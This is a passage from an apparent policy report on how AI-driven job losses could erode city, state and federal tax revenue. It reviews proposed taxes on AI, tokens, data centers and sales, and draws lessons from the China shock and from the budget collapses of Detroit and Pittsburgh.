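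Virginia, the state with the most to gain from data centers, also has the largest positive balance of payments with the federal government, which employs many people there and buys much of its defense equipment and services there. That spending does not depend on data centers, so a shift of work from Manhattan to Loudoun County would add to an existing advantage.

New York's contribution to the federal budget comes mostly from its high earners. The state's taxpayers paid $16,145 per person in federal taxes in 2023, against a national average of $12,662, but the state received about the average amount of federal spending per person. Nationally, the top 1 percent of earners received 22.4 percent of income in 2022 and paid 40.4 percent of federal income tax. If AI replaced well-paid workers, federal revenue would therefore fall by a larger percentage than employment. New York's needs would not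 fall along with its tax payments, and its poverty rate of 14.1 percent was already the ninth highest in the country in 2023.

When a rich state's federal tax payments fall, the federal government at first borrows to cover the loss, as it did in 2023. New Yorkers' federal tax payments fell 8.4 percent that year, or about $29 billion, largely because of inflation and turbulent financial markets. Federal spending in the state fell only 1.7 percent, so New York went from paying $10.3 billion more than it received to receiving $13.3 billion more than it paid. Federal spending across all the states rose slightly, and poorer states lost nothing that year.

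Federal revenue recovered in 2024, and Holland and Schumacher expect New York to become a net contributor again. If payments from the rich states stayed low, Congress would eventually have to borrow more, raise taxes or cut spending. The $29 billion a year is well above the net $16.4 billion that West Virginia received in an average year, excluding Covid aid. Poorer regions would lose only if Congress chose to cut their programs, and those with the largest net gains would have the most to lose.

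A state government can't borrow to cover such a gap, so the loss spreads faster inside a state. An earlier Rockefeller study, from 2011, found that New York City supplied about 45 percent of the state's revenue and received about 40 percent of its spending. In the worked example where the employer keeps the saving, the state loses $6,987 a year when one worker is replaced. If it cut spending by the same percentage everywhere, about $4,200 of the cut would fall outside the city, including on upstate towns that never had the office job.

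### Whether Washington could still afford to help

A national government can insure its regions only if its own revenue holds up. In the same example, the federal government loses $47,684 a year in income and payroll taxes, more than twice what the city and state lose together. It also recovers more, because the 21 percent corporate tax applies to the extra profit wherever the company's customers are, and whether the employer or the AI provider earns it.

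Price and Suresh (2026) analyze four scenarios in the RAND report *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. In these scenarios, displaced workers either find new jobs or do not, and companies either charge monopoly prices for AI or sell it at about what it costs to run. The table applies this framework to the example, assuming that the worker either finds no job or takes one that pays $90,000. It leaves out the taxes that shareholders pay.

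| Yearly change in federal revenue from one replaced worker | Saving becomes company profit | Saving becomes lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Worker finds no job | −$19,544 | −$46,844 |
| Worker takes a $90,000 job | +$5,196 | −$22,104 |

The federal government gains if the worker finds another job and companies keep the saving. Cheap AI is the worst outcome for the federal government, as it was for the city. Price and Suresh reach the same conclusion for the whole economy, warning that many firms could lose their profits to AI products sold at little more than cost, and that falling prices would then shrink tax receipts even if the country produced as much as before.

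They also find that taxes on monopoly profits would not fully replace the lost taxes on wages. The corporate rate would have to roughly double to match the tax on labor. In the example, the rate would need to rise from 21 percent to about 36 percent for the government to break even on a worker who found no new job.

Price and Suresh write that the fiscal shock would be equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers found jobs at similar pay, which seems too pessimistic compared with the table. The difference is probably because the table ignores the time people spend looking for work, when they earn little. If so, the loss would be temporary, and the federal government is well placed to absorb it.

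*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), RAND's follow-up brief, estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers among the most affected. According to the brief, labor taxes provide two-thirds of federal revenue. The earlier report's figure of 84 percent counts all individual income tax, including tax on dividends and capital gains, so two-thirds is the better measure of the revenue at risk.

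Economists who include faster growth are more hopeful. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, a Budget Lab at Yale study, project that by 2030 rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by as much as $216 billion, or about 3 percent. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) attributes this gain, small for a boom, to lower taxes on investment income than on wages. The top federal rate is 37 percent on wages but 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, and retirement accounts and university endowments hold many shares that escape most tax.

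Supporting displaced workers could easily use up the gain. According to Fortune (2026), an earlier Yale study considered paying each displaced worker $42,400 a year, as much as the government spends on a retiree. It found that AI would fully reverse the growth of the national debt only if Washington did not provide this support. Paying that much to the 5.4 million people who lose their jobs in the New York City Comptroller's severe scenario would cost about $229 billion a year, slightly more than Iselin and Nunn's most optimistic gain. The two figures come from different models, but they suggest that Washington could not fund generous support from growth alone.

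World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* is also cautiously positive about the federal debt, which it forecasts would still rise considerably, but by less than without AI. The main reason is that Social Security raises the benefits of people already retired only in line with prices, so spending shrinks relative to the economy when growth is faster.

### A European estimate

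European governments tax labor heavily and pay for most health care and education, so they have more at stake. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model this for the 27 countries of the European Union. They begin with a budget equation, which in simplified notation is:

b = E − a × L − k × (1 − L) − c × (1 − E) − R

Everything is a share of the value the economy produces.

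- b is the government's deficit before interest payments.
- E is spending on public services.
- L is the labor share, and a is the tax rate on it.
- k is the tax rate on income from capital, which is everything that does not go to labor.
- c is the tax rate on private consumption.
- R is all other taxes, minus cash benefits and other spending.

If tax rates and R stay the same, the change in the deficit is:

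Δb = (1 + c) × ΔE − (a − k) × ΔL

When AI lowers the labor share, the deficit grows by that drop times the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital income. Only a fall in public services as a share of the economy can offset this increase.

In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 percent of public-service tasks, and each automated task initially costs 20 percent less. Output grows by 12 percent, yet the deficit rises by nearly 1 percentage point. This assumes that governments expand services as much as people want, given their higher incomes and the services' higher cost.

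Round numbers give nearly the same answer. If public services make up a fifth of the economy, the labor share falls by about 4.5 points, and a 20-point gap between the tax rates adds 0.9 points to the deficit. Tax revenue still rises in this scenario, but more slowly than the economy and the services people expect.

If governments freeze services at their current level, the deficit instead falls by 1.5 points, because the economy grows while services stay the same. Most governments would probably choose something in between. Bastani and colleagues calculate that services could grow by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit, less than the 11.3 percent people would want.

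How much the deficit rises depends mainly on how much more a country taxes labor than capital. In Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the deficit rises by less than a third as much as it does in Greece and Slovakia.

In another variation, foreigners supply all of the additional capital. The deficit then rises even when services are frozen, because the profits leave the country and escape its consumption tax, and sometimes its capital tax. An American city such as New York is in much the same position when the owners of an AI provider live elsewhere.

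The model leaves out unemployment, so it may understate the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. It could also overstate the pressure on budgets, because if governments raised cash benefits only in line with prices or wages, benefits would shrink relative to the economy by more than enough to cancel the rise in the deficit. American retirees would bear the same kind of cost in the debt forecasts.

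A European country that suffered such a loss alone would get little outside help. Oates observed in 2002 that the EU's central budget was too small to stabilize its members' economies, and it is still only about 1 percent of the bloc's income.

### What bond yields suggest

Investors should want a higher interest rate to lend to a city whose prospects have worsened. The earlier finding that American counties with more AI jobs pay less to borrow is the reverse case. *The Local Effects of Artificial Intelligence Investments* (Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring lowered the yield on new municipal bonds by about 0.22 percentage points, which would save a county $2.2 million a year on $1 billion of debt.

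The effect was strongest for long-term bonds and those with low credit ratings, which suggests that investors saw a lower risk of default. Counties with the most AI hiring also collected more property tax over the next three years. Because AI jobs may simply go to places already doing well, the researchers used each county's earlier mix of jobs to predict its AI hiring, and compared neighboring counties. Yields also fell after ChatGPT's release, and fell further where AI hiring had been higher.

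*Artificial intelligence and local debt* repeated the exercise for Belgium, Canada, Germany, Spain and Sweden, and found that borrowing costs were higher where AI job postings were more common. This evidence is much weaker because it rests on only 152 observations, nine of them from Belgium. In a simple comparison, yields are 1.64 points higher for each additional percentage point in AI's share of job postings, but allowing for differences between countries and years reduces that to 0.13. When each region is compared only with itself over time, the relationship turns negative, as in the United States, though the sample is too small to be sure.

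The difference between the two sets of results may still be real. European local governments often borrow through banks or shared agencies, with explicit or implied guarantees, so investors look less closely at any one place. Equalization also takes back part of a successful region's gains. American counties keep more of the gains from a boom and would bear more of the losses from a bust. The American hiring data also end in 2021, before employers could use AI to replace many office workers.

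## Taxes that could reach AI income wherever the servers are

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they do not make a profit, as Ramzanali points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). In 2026 lawmakers and business leaders proposed new taxes that would not depend on profit. Some would tax data centers or their electricity, and others would tax the use of AI, the provider's revenue, the customer's purchase or the owner's wealth. The choice of what to tax determines which government collects the money and whether it keeps collecting after the servers move.

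### Data centers and their electricity

In August 2026 Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a bill to charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centers above 1 megawatt. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 4 percent of the country's electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants to tax data centers' energy. Senator Ron Wyden would instead tax the gross receipts of companies that operate American data centers, and would stop them from deducting the full cost of equipment in the first year.

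The federal government would lose no revenue if an owner moved servers from Virginia to Texas, but it would if the servers went abroad. Tax Foundation researchers raised that risk about Wyden's plan to end the first-year deduction, since the plan would not affect investment in other countries. Virginia's new tax on data centers' electricity is more exposed, because an owner can build the next site in another state.

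Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that electricity is easy to tax because utilities already measure it. They argue for such a tax partly because people who live near data centers may pay more for power and water. A host county can accept losing the revenue when servers move, because most of those costs leave too, but a city that has lost office jobs still has its own costs.

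The tax would also raise very little per job. If the $20,000 of servers in the earlier example drew 0.6 kilowatts day and night, Salinas's tax on them would come to about $53 a year.

### Tokens and AI revenue

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI providers usually charge businesses by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill in August to tax large AI companies either 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever yields more. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and increase as unemployment rises above that level, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

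Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token charges to fund support for displaced workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use. Bramwell reported in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed taxes on AI and digital advertising in September to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. Only the largest technology companies would pay these taxes.

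The investor Mark Cuban suggested a fixed federal tax per token. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarizes several objections from the critic Dave Friedman. One concerns token prices, which Friedman says have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10 percent to a price of $10, but after a two-hundredfold fall the price would be 5 cents and the same tax would add 2,000 percent. If Congress cut the tax in line with prices, the tax per token would soon be close to nothing. A percentage tax such as Casar's or Weinberg's avoids this problem because its revenue follows total spending on AI, which can grow while prices fall.

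Friedman also objects that providers write the software that splits text into tokens, so they could redesign it to count fewer. In an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, Casar says the bill taxes the higher of two amounts to prevent this. At the opening rates, those amounts are 3 percent of AI revenue and 2 percent of token value, so the revenue amount is higher unless a company's AI revenue is less than two-thirds of what its tokens are worth. Most companies would therefore pay the tax on revenue, and the token count would matter mainly for a company that bundles AI into other products and reports little revenue from it.

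A harder objection to answer is that a tax only American providers pay makes foreign models relatively cheaper. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, warned that AI development "goes elsewhere" if the country taxes it, as Fulton reported in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (2026). Congress could reduce the problem by taxing every sale to an American customer, whoever the seller is. Lucas Irwin, a researcher at Oxford, favors charging a token tax at the point of sale, according to INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*.

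Even then, an employer can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run for free, without a taxable sale. According to its summary, Rep. Greg Casar's bill would make a company that runs such a model pay if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That would be difficult to prove, especially when the employer simply hires fewer people.

The federal government would collect all of these taxes, and a city would get back only what Congress chose to send it. Casar's proposal would fund grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits and others for jobs in housing, infrastructure and care, but those terms don't tie a city's grant to the tax revenue it has lost.

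### The customer's purchase

A tax on what customers buy still applies when servers move, because the customers don't move with them. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend shifting toward such taxes as wages shrink. They would tax AI services that households buy, such as a chatbot subscription, and exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, because taxing business use would cause tax pyramiding and slow investment. For the same reasons, they oppose taxes on robots and compute for now, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

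Their advice would change if AI systems eventually ran companies on their own and reinvested nearly everything they earned. Little of that output would reach human consumers, so a consumption tax would miss most of it, and governments might have to tax the growth of the systems' resources directly. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, but Anthropic had no say in the article.

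The exemption for business use would be expensive for New York City. The employer in the earlier example would owe no sales tax on its $20,000 AI bill, so the city would lose the $900 it probably collects now. The city could recover the money only by taxing what the employer sells, but New York does not charge sales tax on legal fees or most banking.

A value-added tax would solve this problem for the country as a whole, but the revenue would go to the federal government. Businesses would get back the tax on their purchases, and the final customer would pay tax on the full price.

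The Tax Foundation also wants a value-added tax, but no special tax on AI. Muresianu’s *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* argues that there is no sign yet of massive job losses and that Congress should choose reforms that make sense whatever AI does. Muresianu likens a tax meant to slow AI to a tax on railroads in the 19th century or on inventory software in the 1980s. The corporate income tax already covers AI profits. To help displaced workers, Muresianu would let employers deduct more of their training costs and change unemployment insurance so that it does less to discourage hiring.

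Muresianu lists Korinek and Lockwood among the supporters of AI taxes, although the two sides mostly agree. Both prefer to tax consumption and leave equipment untaxed. They disagree about how much AI is likely to shrink wages as a share of income, and so about how urgent the change is.

Muresianu also argues that the tax code doesn't favor machines over people, because employers can deduct wages in full. Bill Gates, who wants to tax tokens and robots, says the code "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." They are counting different taxes. An employer can deduct both a salary and an AI bill, but the salary is also subject to income and payroll tax. The federal government collects $47,684 on the $150,000 salary in the example, and it collects nothing on the AI bill unless the provider makes a profit.

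### The owner's profit and wealth

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a one-time tax that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pay in shares. Under the bill text, the Treasury would end up with 50 percent of each company's equity. A company that paid by issuing new shares would have to issue as many as it already had. The government would then have a half share in each company's future profits, wherever the servers were.

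Other researchers would rather raise taxes on capital in general. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warned that a tax on AI alone would probably do far less than its supporters hope, Leddy reported.

California has more to gain than most states from a tax on owners, because so many founders of AI companies live there. A proposal for a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth went onto the state's November 2026 ballot after Governor Gavin Newsom failed to reach a deal with the union behind it, according to Greene (2026). Such a tax depends on where the owners live, not on where the servers are. A one-time tax gives owners less reason to leave than a yearly one, though some may leave because they expect another.

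The table applies several of these taxes to the employer's $20,000 AI bill.

| Tax | Rate | Who collects | Yearly tax on the AI bill | Does the revenue survive if the servers move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (Salinas) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Federal government | About $53 | Only if they stay in the country |
| Tokens or AI revenue (Casar) | 2% or 3%, whichever yields more | Federal government | $600 | Yes, if foreign providers also pay |
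| Token charges (Weinberg) | 10% | Federal government | $2,000 | Yes, if foreign providers also pay |
| Customer's purchase (New York sales tax) | 8.5% | State and city | $1,700 | Yes |
| Company shares (Sanders) | 50%, once | Federal government | None | Yes |
| Billionaires' wealth (California) | 5%, once | State | None | Yes, if the owners stay |

In this example, the federal government loses $19,544 a year if the worker doesn't find another job and companies keep the saving. Casar's tax would recover about 3 percent of that. It would also apply to AI that replaces nobody, so its total revenue could be much higher than an estimate based only on lost jobs.

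### A simulation of where the revenue goes

Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated a country that buys its AI from a foreign company. In his simulation, robots do an increasing share of routine work, and AI takes over knowledge work almost completely. The foreign company charges well above its costs, and Wossnig assumed that the extra profit equals a quarter of the value that knowledge work produces, or about 13 percent of the economy's output. The company collects this profit as a license fee, which customers deduct from their taxable profit, so the country's corporate tax misses nearly all of it.

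Wossnig then modeled other taxes. A 15 percent tax on income from robots raised 1.5 percent of output, because robots have to be where they work. A 10 percent levy on the value of AI used in the country raised 3.7 percent, and a 30 percent withholding tax on the license fees leaving the country raised about 3.9 percent. Moving 80 percent of the servers abroad did not change the revenue from the levy or the withholding tax.

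That result follows from how the taxes are defined. The levy applies to value that customers use in the country, and the withholding tax applies to payments that cross the border, so the location of the servers could not affect either. Wossnig acknowledges this and says that a tax on the servers would lose revenue. The simulation is therefore best read as a consistent explanation of why the choice of tax matters.

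It is more informative about how the foreign company might respond. Instead of moving servers, the company can record its income in a low-tax country. With the taxes combined, this reduced revenue from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. The company might also offer less AI in a country that taxes it. When the model included this response, output fell to about 78 percent of its untaxed level and revenue was 5 to 25 percent lower than without it. Revenue kept rising as Wossnig raised the levy to 40 percent. However, Wossnig capped the economic damage in this part of the model, so the result does not rule out that revenue would start to fall at some rate.

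The assumptions about profit are the most uncertain. The leading AI companies were losing money when Wossnig wrote, and they can earn large, lasting profits only if few competitors catch up. When Wossnig assumed that competition from free open-weight models would eliminate the profit, there was little left to tax. The city in the earlier example also recovers very little when competition passes the saving to customers. The 30 percent withholding rate is well above what most tax treaties allow.

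Wossnig's main conclusion is that places that own AI need different taxes from places that buy it. Ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains can reach the profit where the owners are residents, as in the United States, though the companies may leave. Those taxes miss the profit when the owners are foreign, as in Britain, so the country has to tax AI revenue or payments at its border.

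American states differ in much the same way. California is closer to an owner, while New York mostly buys AI from companies based elsewhere, so its best prospect is a tax on sales to customers in the state. But Wossnig's model covers whole countries, and a state can't tax payments at its border as a country can.

### What a state or city can do alone

Extending the sales tax to AI services is the most direct step. In July 2025 Maryland began charging a 3 percent sales tax on data and information technology services, according to Venable's *Maryland Enacts 3% Sales Tax on Technology and Data Services* (2025). DLA Piper's *States Continue the Push to Impose Sales Tax on Electronic Services* (2026) explains that the tax covers data processing, hosting and software publishing. The tax therefore probably applies to most AI services that businesses buy.

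Businesses complained of tax pyramiding. A bill to exempt business inputs would have cost about 37 percent of the expected revenue, and some companies were considering moving to nearby states, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Maryland Seeks Carveouts on Tech Sales Tax to Avoid Job Loss* (2026). A tax like Maryland's applies wherever an AI provider puts its servers, but customers can avoid it by moving their offices. In May 2026 the state enacted a narrower exemption, for sales between companies in the same corporate group.

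Washington State went further in 2025 by extending its sales tax to many services, but in 2026 its legislature voted to reverse the expansion from January 2029, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The state kept another 2025 law that adds 0.5 percentage points to the gross receipts tax of businesses with more than $250 million of taxable receipts in Washington, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

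A city can sometimes tax online software even if its state does not. Illinois does not, but Chicago taxes software that people in the city use over the internet, at a rate of 11 percent in 2025. Illinois treats chatbots as this kind of software, so Chicago's tax probably covers AI subscriptions too.

A state can also change how it apportions profit. Suppose a company has 20 percent of its property, 40 percent of its payroll and 10 percent of its sales in a state, and then replaces half of its staff there with AI.

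| Share of profit the state can tax | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Property, payroll and sales count equally | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Only sales count | 10% | 10% |

Counting only sales protects the state from the loss, but the state starts with less than half as much profit to tax. New York and California have already made this change, so they have little more to gain. San Francisco still counts payroll when it taxes worldwide sales. If the city counted only local sales, staff cuts would no longer lower its business tax revenue, but it could no longer tax the worldwide sales that are now growing fastest.

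The remaining option is to replace wage taxes. Land cannot move, and Korinek and Lockwood list undeveloped land among the things governments can tax without discouraging investment. But land in Manhattan is valuable largely because well-paid people work there, so its value would fall too if their jobs disappeared. New York City would also have to raise its property tax by about 55 percent to replace its income tax, far beyond the state constitution's limit. A gross receipts tax would still raise revenue when companies make no profit, but it causes pyramiding, where tax builds up at each stage of production, and it raises less when AI lowers prices.

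### Legal limits

Most cities need their state's permission for a new tax. Ramzanali marks which of the 34 taxes local governments could adopt, but cautions that some need state approval and that lawyers dispute some of the local powers. New York City could not copy Chicago's software tax without the state legislature's approval.

The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and the Supreme Court has ruled that it also limits state taxes. A state may tax an out-of-state company only if the company has a real connection to the state. Since 2018, selling enough to customers in the state has counted as such a connection. The state may tax only its fair share of the company's business and may not treat outsiders worse than local companies.

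New York can therefore tax every AI provider's sales to New Yorkers in the same way. It can't charge more when the servers are in Virginia or tax only payments to out-of-state providers, so it can't use Wossnig's withholding tax.

A federal law, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, also bars states from taxing an online service more heavily than a similar service sold offline. A state that taxed legal advice from an AI model but not from a lawyer would risk a lawsuit. Maryland has spent years in court over its 2021 tax on digital advertising, partly because of this law. Miller (2026), in *The Inevitability of Robo-Taxes*, cites the dispute as a warning to states that want to tax AI companies' advertising, but still urges states to act before Congress does.

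Congress could also take the decision away from the states. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national AI policy that would override most state AI laws, Fulton reported. Whether the policy affected taxes would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

Some places also need voters to approve a tax, and the threshold may be high. In California, a local tax for a specific purpose now needs only a simple majority if residents put it on the ballot by collecting signatures. Proposition 43, on the November 2026 ballot, would raise that to two-thirds for measures approved after January 1, 2027, according to the California Secretary of State. In June 2026, San Francisco voters rejected Measure D, which would have raised taxes on some large companies with highly paid executives, with 53.64 percent opposed in the results reported by Fox Business' *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies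 with highly paid executives*.

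## What happened to local budgets when factories closed

A city that cannot tax AI income has to raise its existing taxes or cut services. American factory cities have faced the same choice since the 1950s. Economists could measure the effects of local job losses after 1990 because the surge of imports from China hit some places much harder than others.

### From a closed plant to a city budget

The damage usually spreads in this order:

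1. A plant closes. The city soon loses wage tax, if it has one, and eventually property tax on the plant.
2. The former workers spend less, so shops and suppliers cut staff too, and sales tax revenue falls.
3. Fewer people can afford to buy homes, and house prices drop. Property tax revenue follows once assessors lower their valuations.
4. The city raises tax rates, cuts services or borrows to put off doing either.
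5. Some of the residents and companies that can leave do so, because they now pay more for less. The tax base shrinks again.
6. The city still owes the debts and pensions it took on when it was larger, and fewer taxpayers remain to pay them.

Suppose a city raises $100 million by taxing $5 billion of property at 2 percent, and spends $20 million of it on debts and pensions. If the property loses a fifth of its value, revenue falls to $80 million. The city still owes the $20 million, so it has $60 million for services instead of $80 million, a cut of 25 percent. To avoid the cut, it would have to raise the rate to 2.5 percent. If the higher rate then drove away 5 percent of the remaining property, the city would collect $95 million.

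In this example, the higher rate raises money as long as it drives away less than a fifth of the remaining property. One round of losses therefore doesn't ruin a city, but a city gets into trouble when the losses continue for decades or when debts and pensions take a large share of revenue.

### How long import competition depressed local areas

In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work, between 2000 and 2019. They measured each zone's exposure to Chinese imports by which industries employed its workers and how fast those imports grew in each industry. American factories might have been declining for other reasons, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the import growth that came from China itself.

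Imports from China stopped gaining American market share around 2010, but the places whose factories competed with them did not recover. One estimate is that import competition lowered the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline. About 86 percent of that loss carried through to overall employment, because other employers did not take on the workers.

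Few people moved away, and the population shrank measurably only among immigrants and among American-born adults aged 25 to 39. Between 2000 and 2019, income per person grew about 1.8 percentage points less in a heavily exposed zone than in a lightly exposed one. Government benefits replaced little of the lost income, and most of the increase in benefits came from Social Security and Medicare as people stopped working.

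The method compares places with each other, so it can't show how many jobs the whole country lost. But it is good evidence that the damage was local and lasting. Coal areas followed the same pattern, and their employment rates were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

The results differed sharply between places with many college graduates and places with few. The table shows the estimated effect, by 2019, of each percentage point of market share that local industries lost to Chinese imports.

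| Outcome | Zones with few graduates | Zones with many graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people with factory jobs | −1.74 points | Smaller fall |
| Share with any job | −2.47 points | Rise, of uncertain size |
| Working-age population | No clear change | −9.1% |
| Income per person | Lower | Lower at first, then little different from 2016 |

North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed places in the country, but they differed greatly in factory employment and education. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people in North Hickory, a furniture-making area, had factory jobs and 16 percent had a college degree. In Raleigh-Cary, 17 percent had factory jobs and 34 percent had a degree. Knowledge cities are much more like Raleigh-Cary, so after a large loss of office jobs, their residents would probably be quicker to move away and less likely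 to stay there without work.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau records to follow individual workers, and found that the places recovered but the workers did not. After 2010, new jobs in other industries more than replaced the lost factory jobs. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* puts the net gain at about 2 percentage points by 2019. The new jobs went mostly to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American job. Many were in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics, and paid less than factory work.

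The 2021 and 2025 findings are compatible because exposed places also kept more of their residents than other places did. They had more jobs, but a smaller share of their people worked. A city that taxes wages could therefore regain all its lost jobs and still collect less than before.

### What local governments lost

In *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, Feler and Senses used the same measure of import exposure to study local government budgets between 1990 and 2007. Imports per worker grew by $4,310 between 2000 and 2007 in the most exposed quarter of commuting zones and by $243 in the least exposed quarter. Average household income fell by 1.6 percent in the most exposed quarter and rose by nearly 8 percent in the least exposed.

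The table shows the estimated effect of each additional $1,000 of imports per worker. The percentages come from a draft of Feler and Senses's 2017 study.

| Outcome | Change relative to less exposed places |
|---|---|
| Average household income | −1.5% |
| Median house value | −5.4% |
| Revenue that local governments raise themselves, per person | −2.9% |
| Total local revenue, per person | −1.9% |
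| Spending on public welfare, per person | −7.7% |
| Spending on public housing, per person | −6.8% |
| Spending on public transport, per person | −2.4% |
| Spending on schools, per person | −0.9% |
| Spending on police and fire services, per person | No clear change |
| Property crime rate | +3.5% |

House values fell more than three times as much as income. About half of the lost tax revenue was from property tax, and the rest was from local taxes on sales, income and vehicles. State and federal aid did not rise to fill the gap.

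Local governments made their largest cuts to the services that poor residents use most, as more residents were becoming poor. Police budgets held steady, but property crime rose anyway. The percentage a city cuts from a budget can therefore understate how much its services worsen, because more people need them.

These losses are relative, because local revenue per person grew in both groups of places but more slowly where imports hit harder. Going from the least to the most exposed quarter of places lowers revenue by about 8 percent over a decade. A city with reserves could manage that loss if nothing else went wrong.

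*A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"* (Wang, Spreen and Yang, 2022) reanalyzed the data and mostly confirmed the results. It also examined what local governments gave up to balance their budgets. Much of the spending cut came from fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, and the exposed governments drew down their cash and investments more than others did. Residents may not notice a postponed roof repair or a smaller reserve for years, so a budget can look healthier than it is.

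*Industrial automation and local public goods*, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers in the *Journal of Public Economics*, linked robots to falls in revenue, school spending and test scores. These effects are a closer parallel to AI than those of imports, because a factory that installs robots can stay open and produce more while its wage bill shrinks, leaving the city with a plant to tax but less taxable pay.

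State support held up on average in the trade study but fell in the robot study. One likely reason is that car makers use many of the robots and are concentrated in a few states, so those state governments lost revenue too. New York State would have a similar problem if AI replaced office workers, since it depends on New York City for much of its revenue.

### Detroit

Detroit had 1.85 million residents in 1950 and about 685,000 at the end of 2012, according to the City of Detroit's *Proposal for Creditors* (2013). Factory closures caused only part of this decline. The Detroit Free Press's *How Detroit went broke* (2013) describes how new highways and federal subsidies drew families to the suburbs, where discrimination kept out many Black buyers, and how foreign car makers later took business from the local industry.

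The assessed value of Detroit's property fell 77 percent in 50 years, after inflation. To collect the same amount from property, the city would have had to more than quadruple its tax rate. It raised rates and added new taxes. Detroit introduced an income tax of 1 percent in 1962, then raised it to 2 percent for residents in 1968 and 3 percent in the early 1980s. It began taxing utility bills in 1971 and casinos in 1999. Total property tax on homeowners, including county and school taxes, rose from about $45 per $1,000 of taxable value in the mid-1960s to $88 in 1991.

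Despite these tax increases, Detroit's revenue fell 40 percent after inflation between 1962 and 2012. The increases did raise money. Income tax revenue from residents doubled between 1981 and 1986, and Mayor Coleman Young combined that increase with deep staff cuts. But higher taxes also gave people another reason to leave. By 2012, the average Detroit resident paid $1,207 a year in taxes on an income of $15,261, or about 8 percent. In the suburb of Livonia, the average resident paid $590 on an income of $31,959, or less than 2 percent. Detroit also taxed commuters' income at half the resident rate, so workers could halve that tax by moving to Livonia and keeping their Detroit jobs.

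Detroit was slow to shrink its government. It had cut only 28 percent of its workers by 2004, and in the prosperous 1990s it hired more than 1,100 people while still losing residents. Spending on retirees' health care rose 46 percent between 2000 and 2012. In 2005 the city borrowed $1.44 billion for its pension funds, which the Detroit Free Press calculated could cost $2.8 billion to repay over 22 years.

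Detroit's general fund revenue, excluding borrowed money, fell from about $1.32 billion in fiscal 2008 to $1.11 billion in fiscal 2012 (City of Detroit, 2013). The city spent more than it collected in each of those years. By 2012, debt payments and retirees' benefits took more than 38 percent of revenue. About 40 percent of the street lights did not work in April 2013, and the city had closed 210 of its 317 parks in a single year. It filed for bankruptcy on July 18, 2013, owing roughly $18 billion.

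Accounts differ on how much of this was avoidable. The Detroit Free Press concluded that officials missed many chances to prevent the bankruptcy, and the Pew Research Center (2013) endorsed that analysis. For example, pension officials paid out about $1 billion in bonuses between 1985 and 2008. That money would have been worth more than $1.9 billion by 2013, though this was only about a tenth of what the city owed. The city's own account, which blames its economy more, came from an emergency manager who was asking creditors to accept less. Better decisions might have kept Detroit out of bankruptcy, but any government would have had to shrink drastically after losing most of its tax base, and the city would still have been poor, with few services.

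### Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh lost almost as large a share of its residents as Detroit, falling from about 677,000 in 1950 to 309,000 in 2011. Most of the region's steel mills closed in the 1980s, but the city's finances did not fail until 2003, when it laid off hundreds of workers and the state declared it financially distressed. State oversight lasted until 2018. Pittsburgh never went bankrupt, and its services declined far less than Detroit's.

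| | Detroit | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Change in population, 1950–2011 | −61% | −54% |
| Violent crimes per 1,000 residents, 2011 | 21 | 8 |
| Working street lights per square mile, 2013 | 370 | 682 |
| Financial crisis | Bankruptcy in 2013 | State oversight, 2003–2018 |

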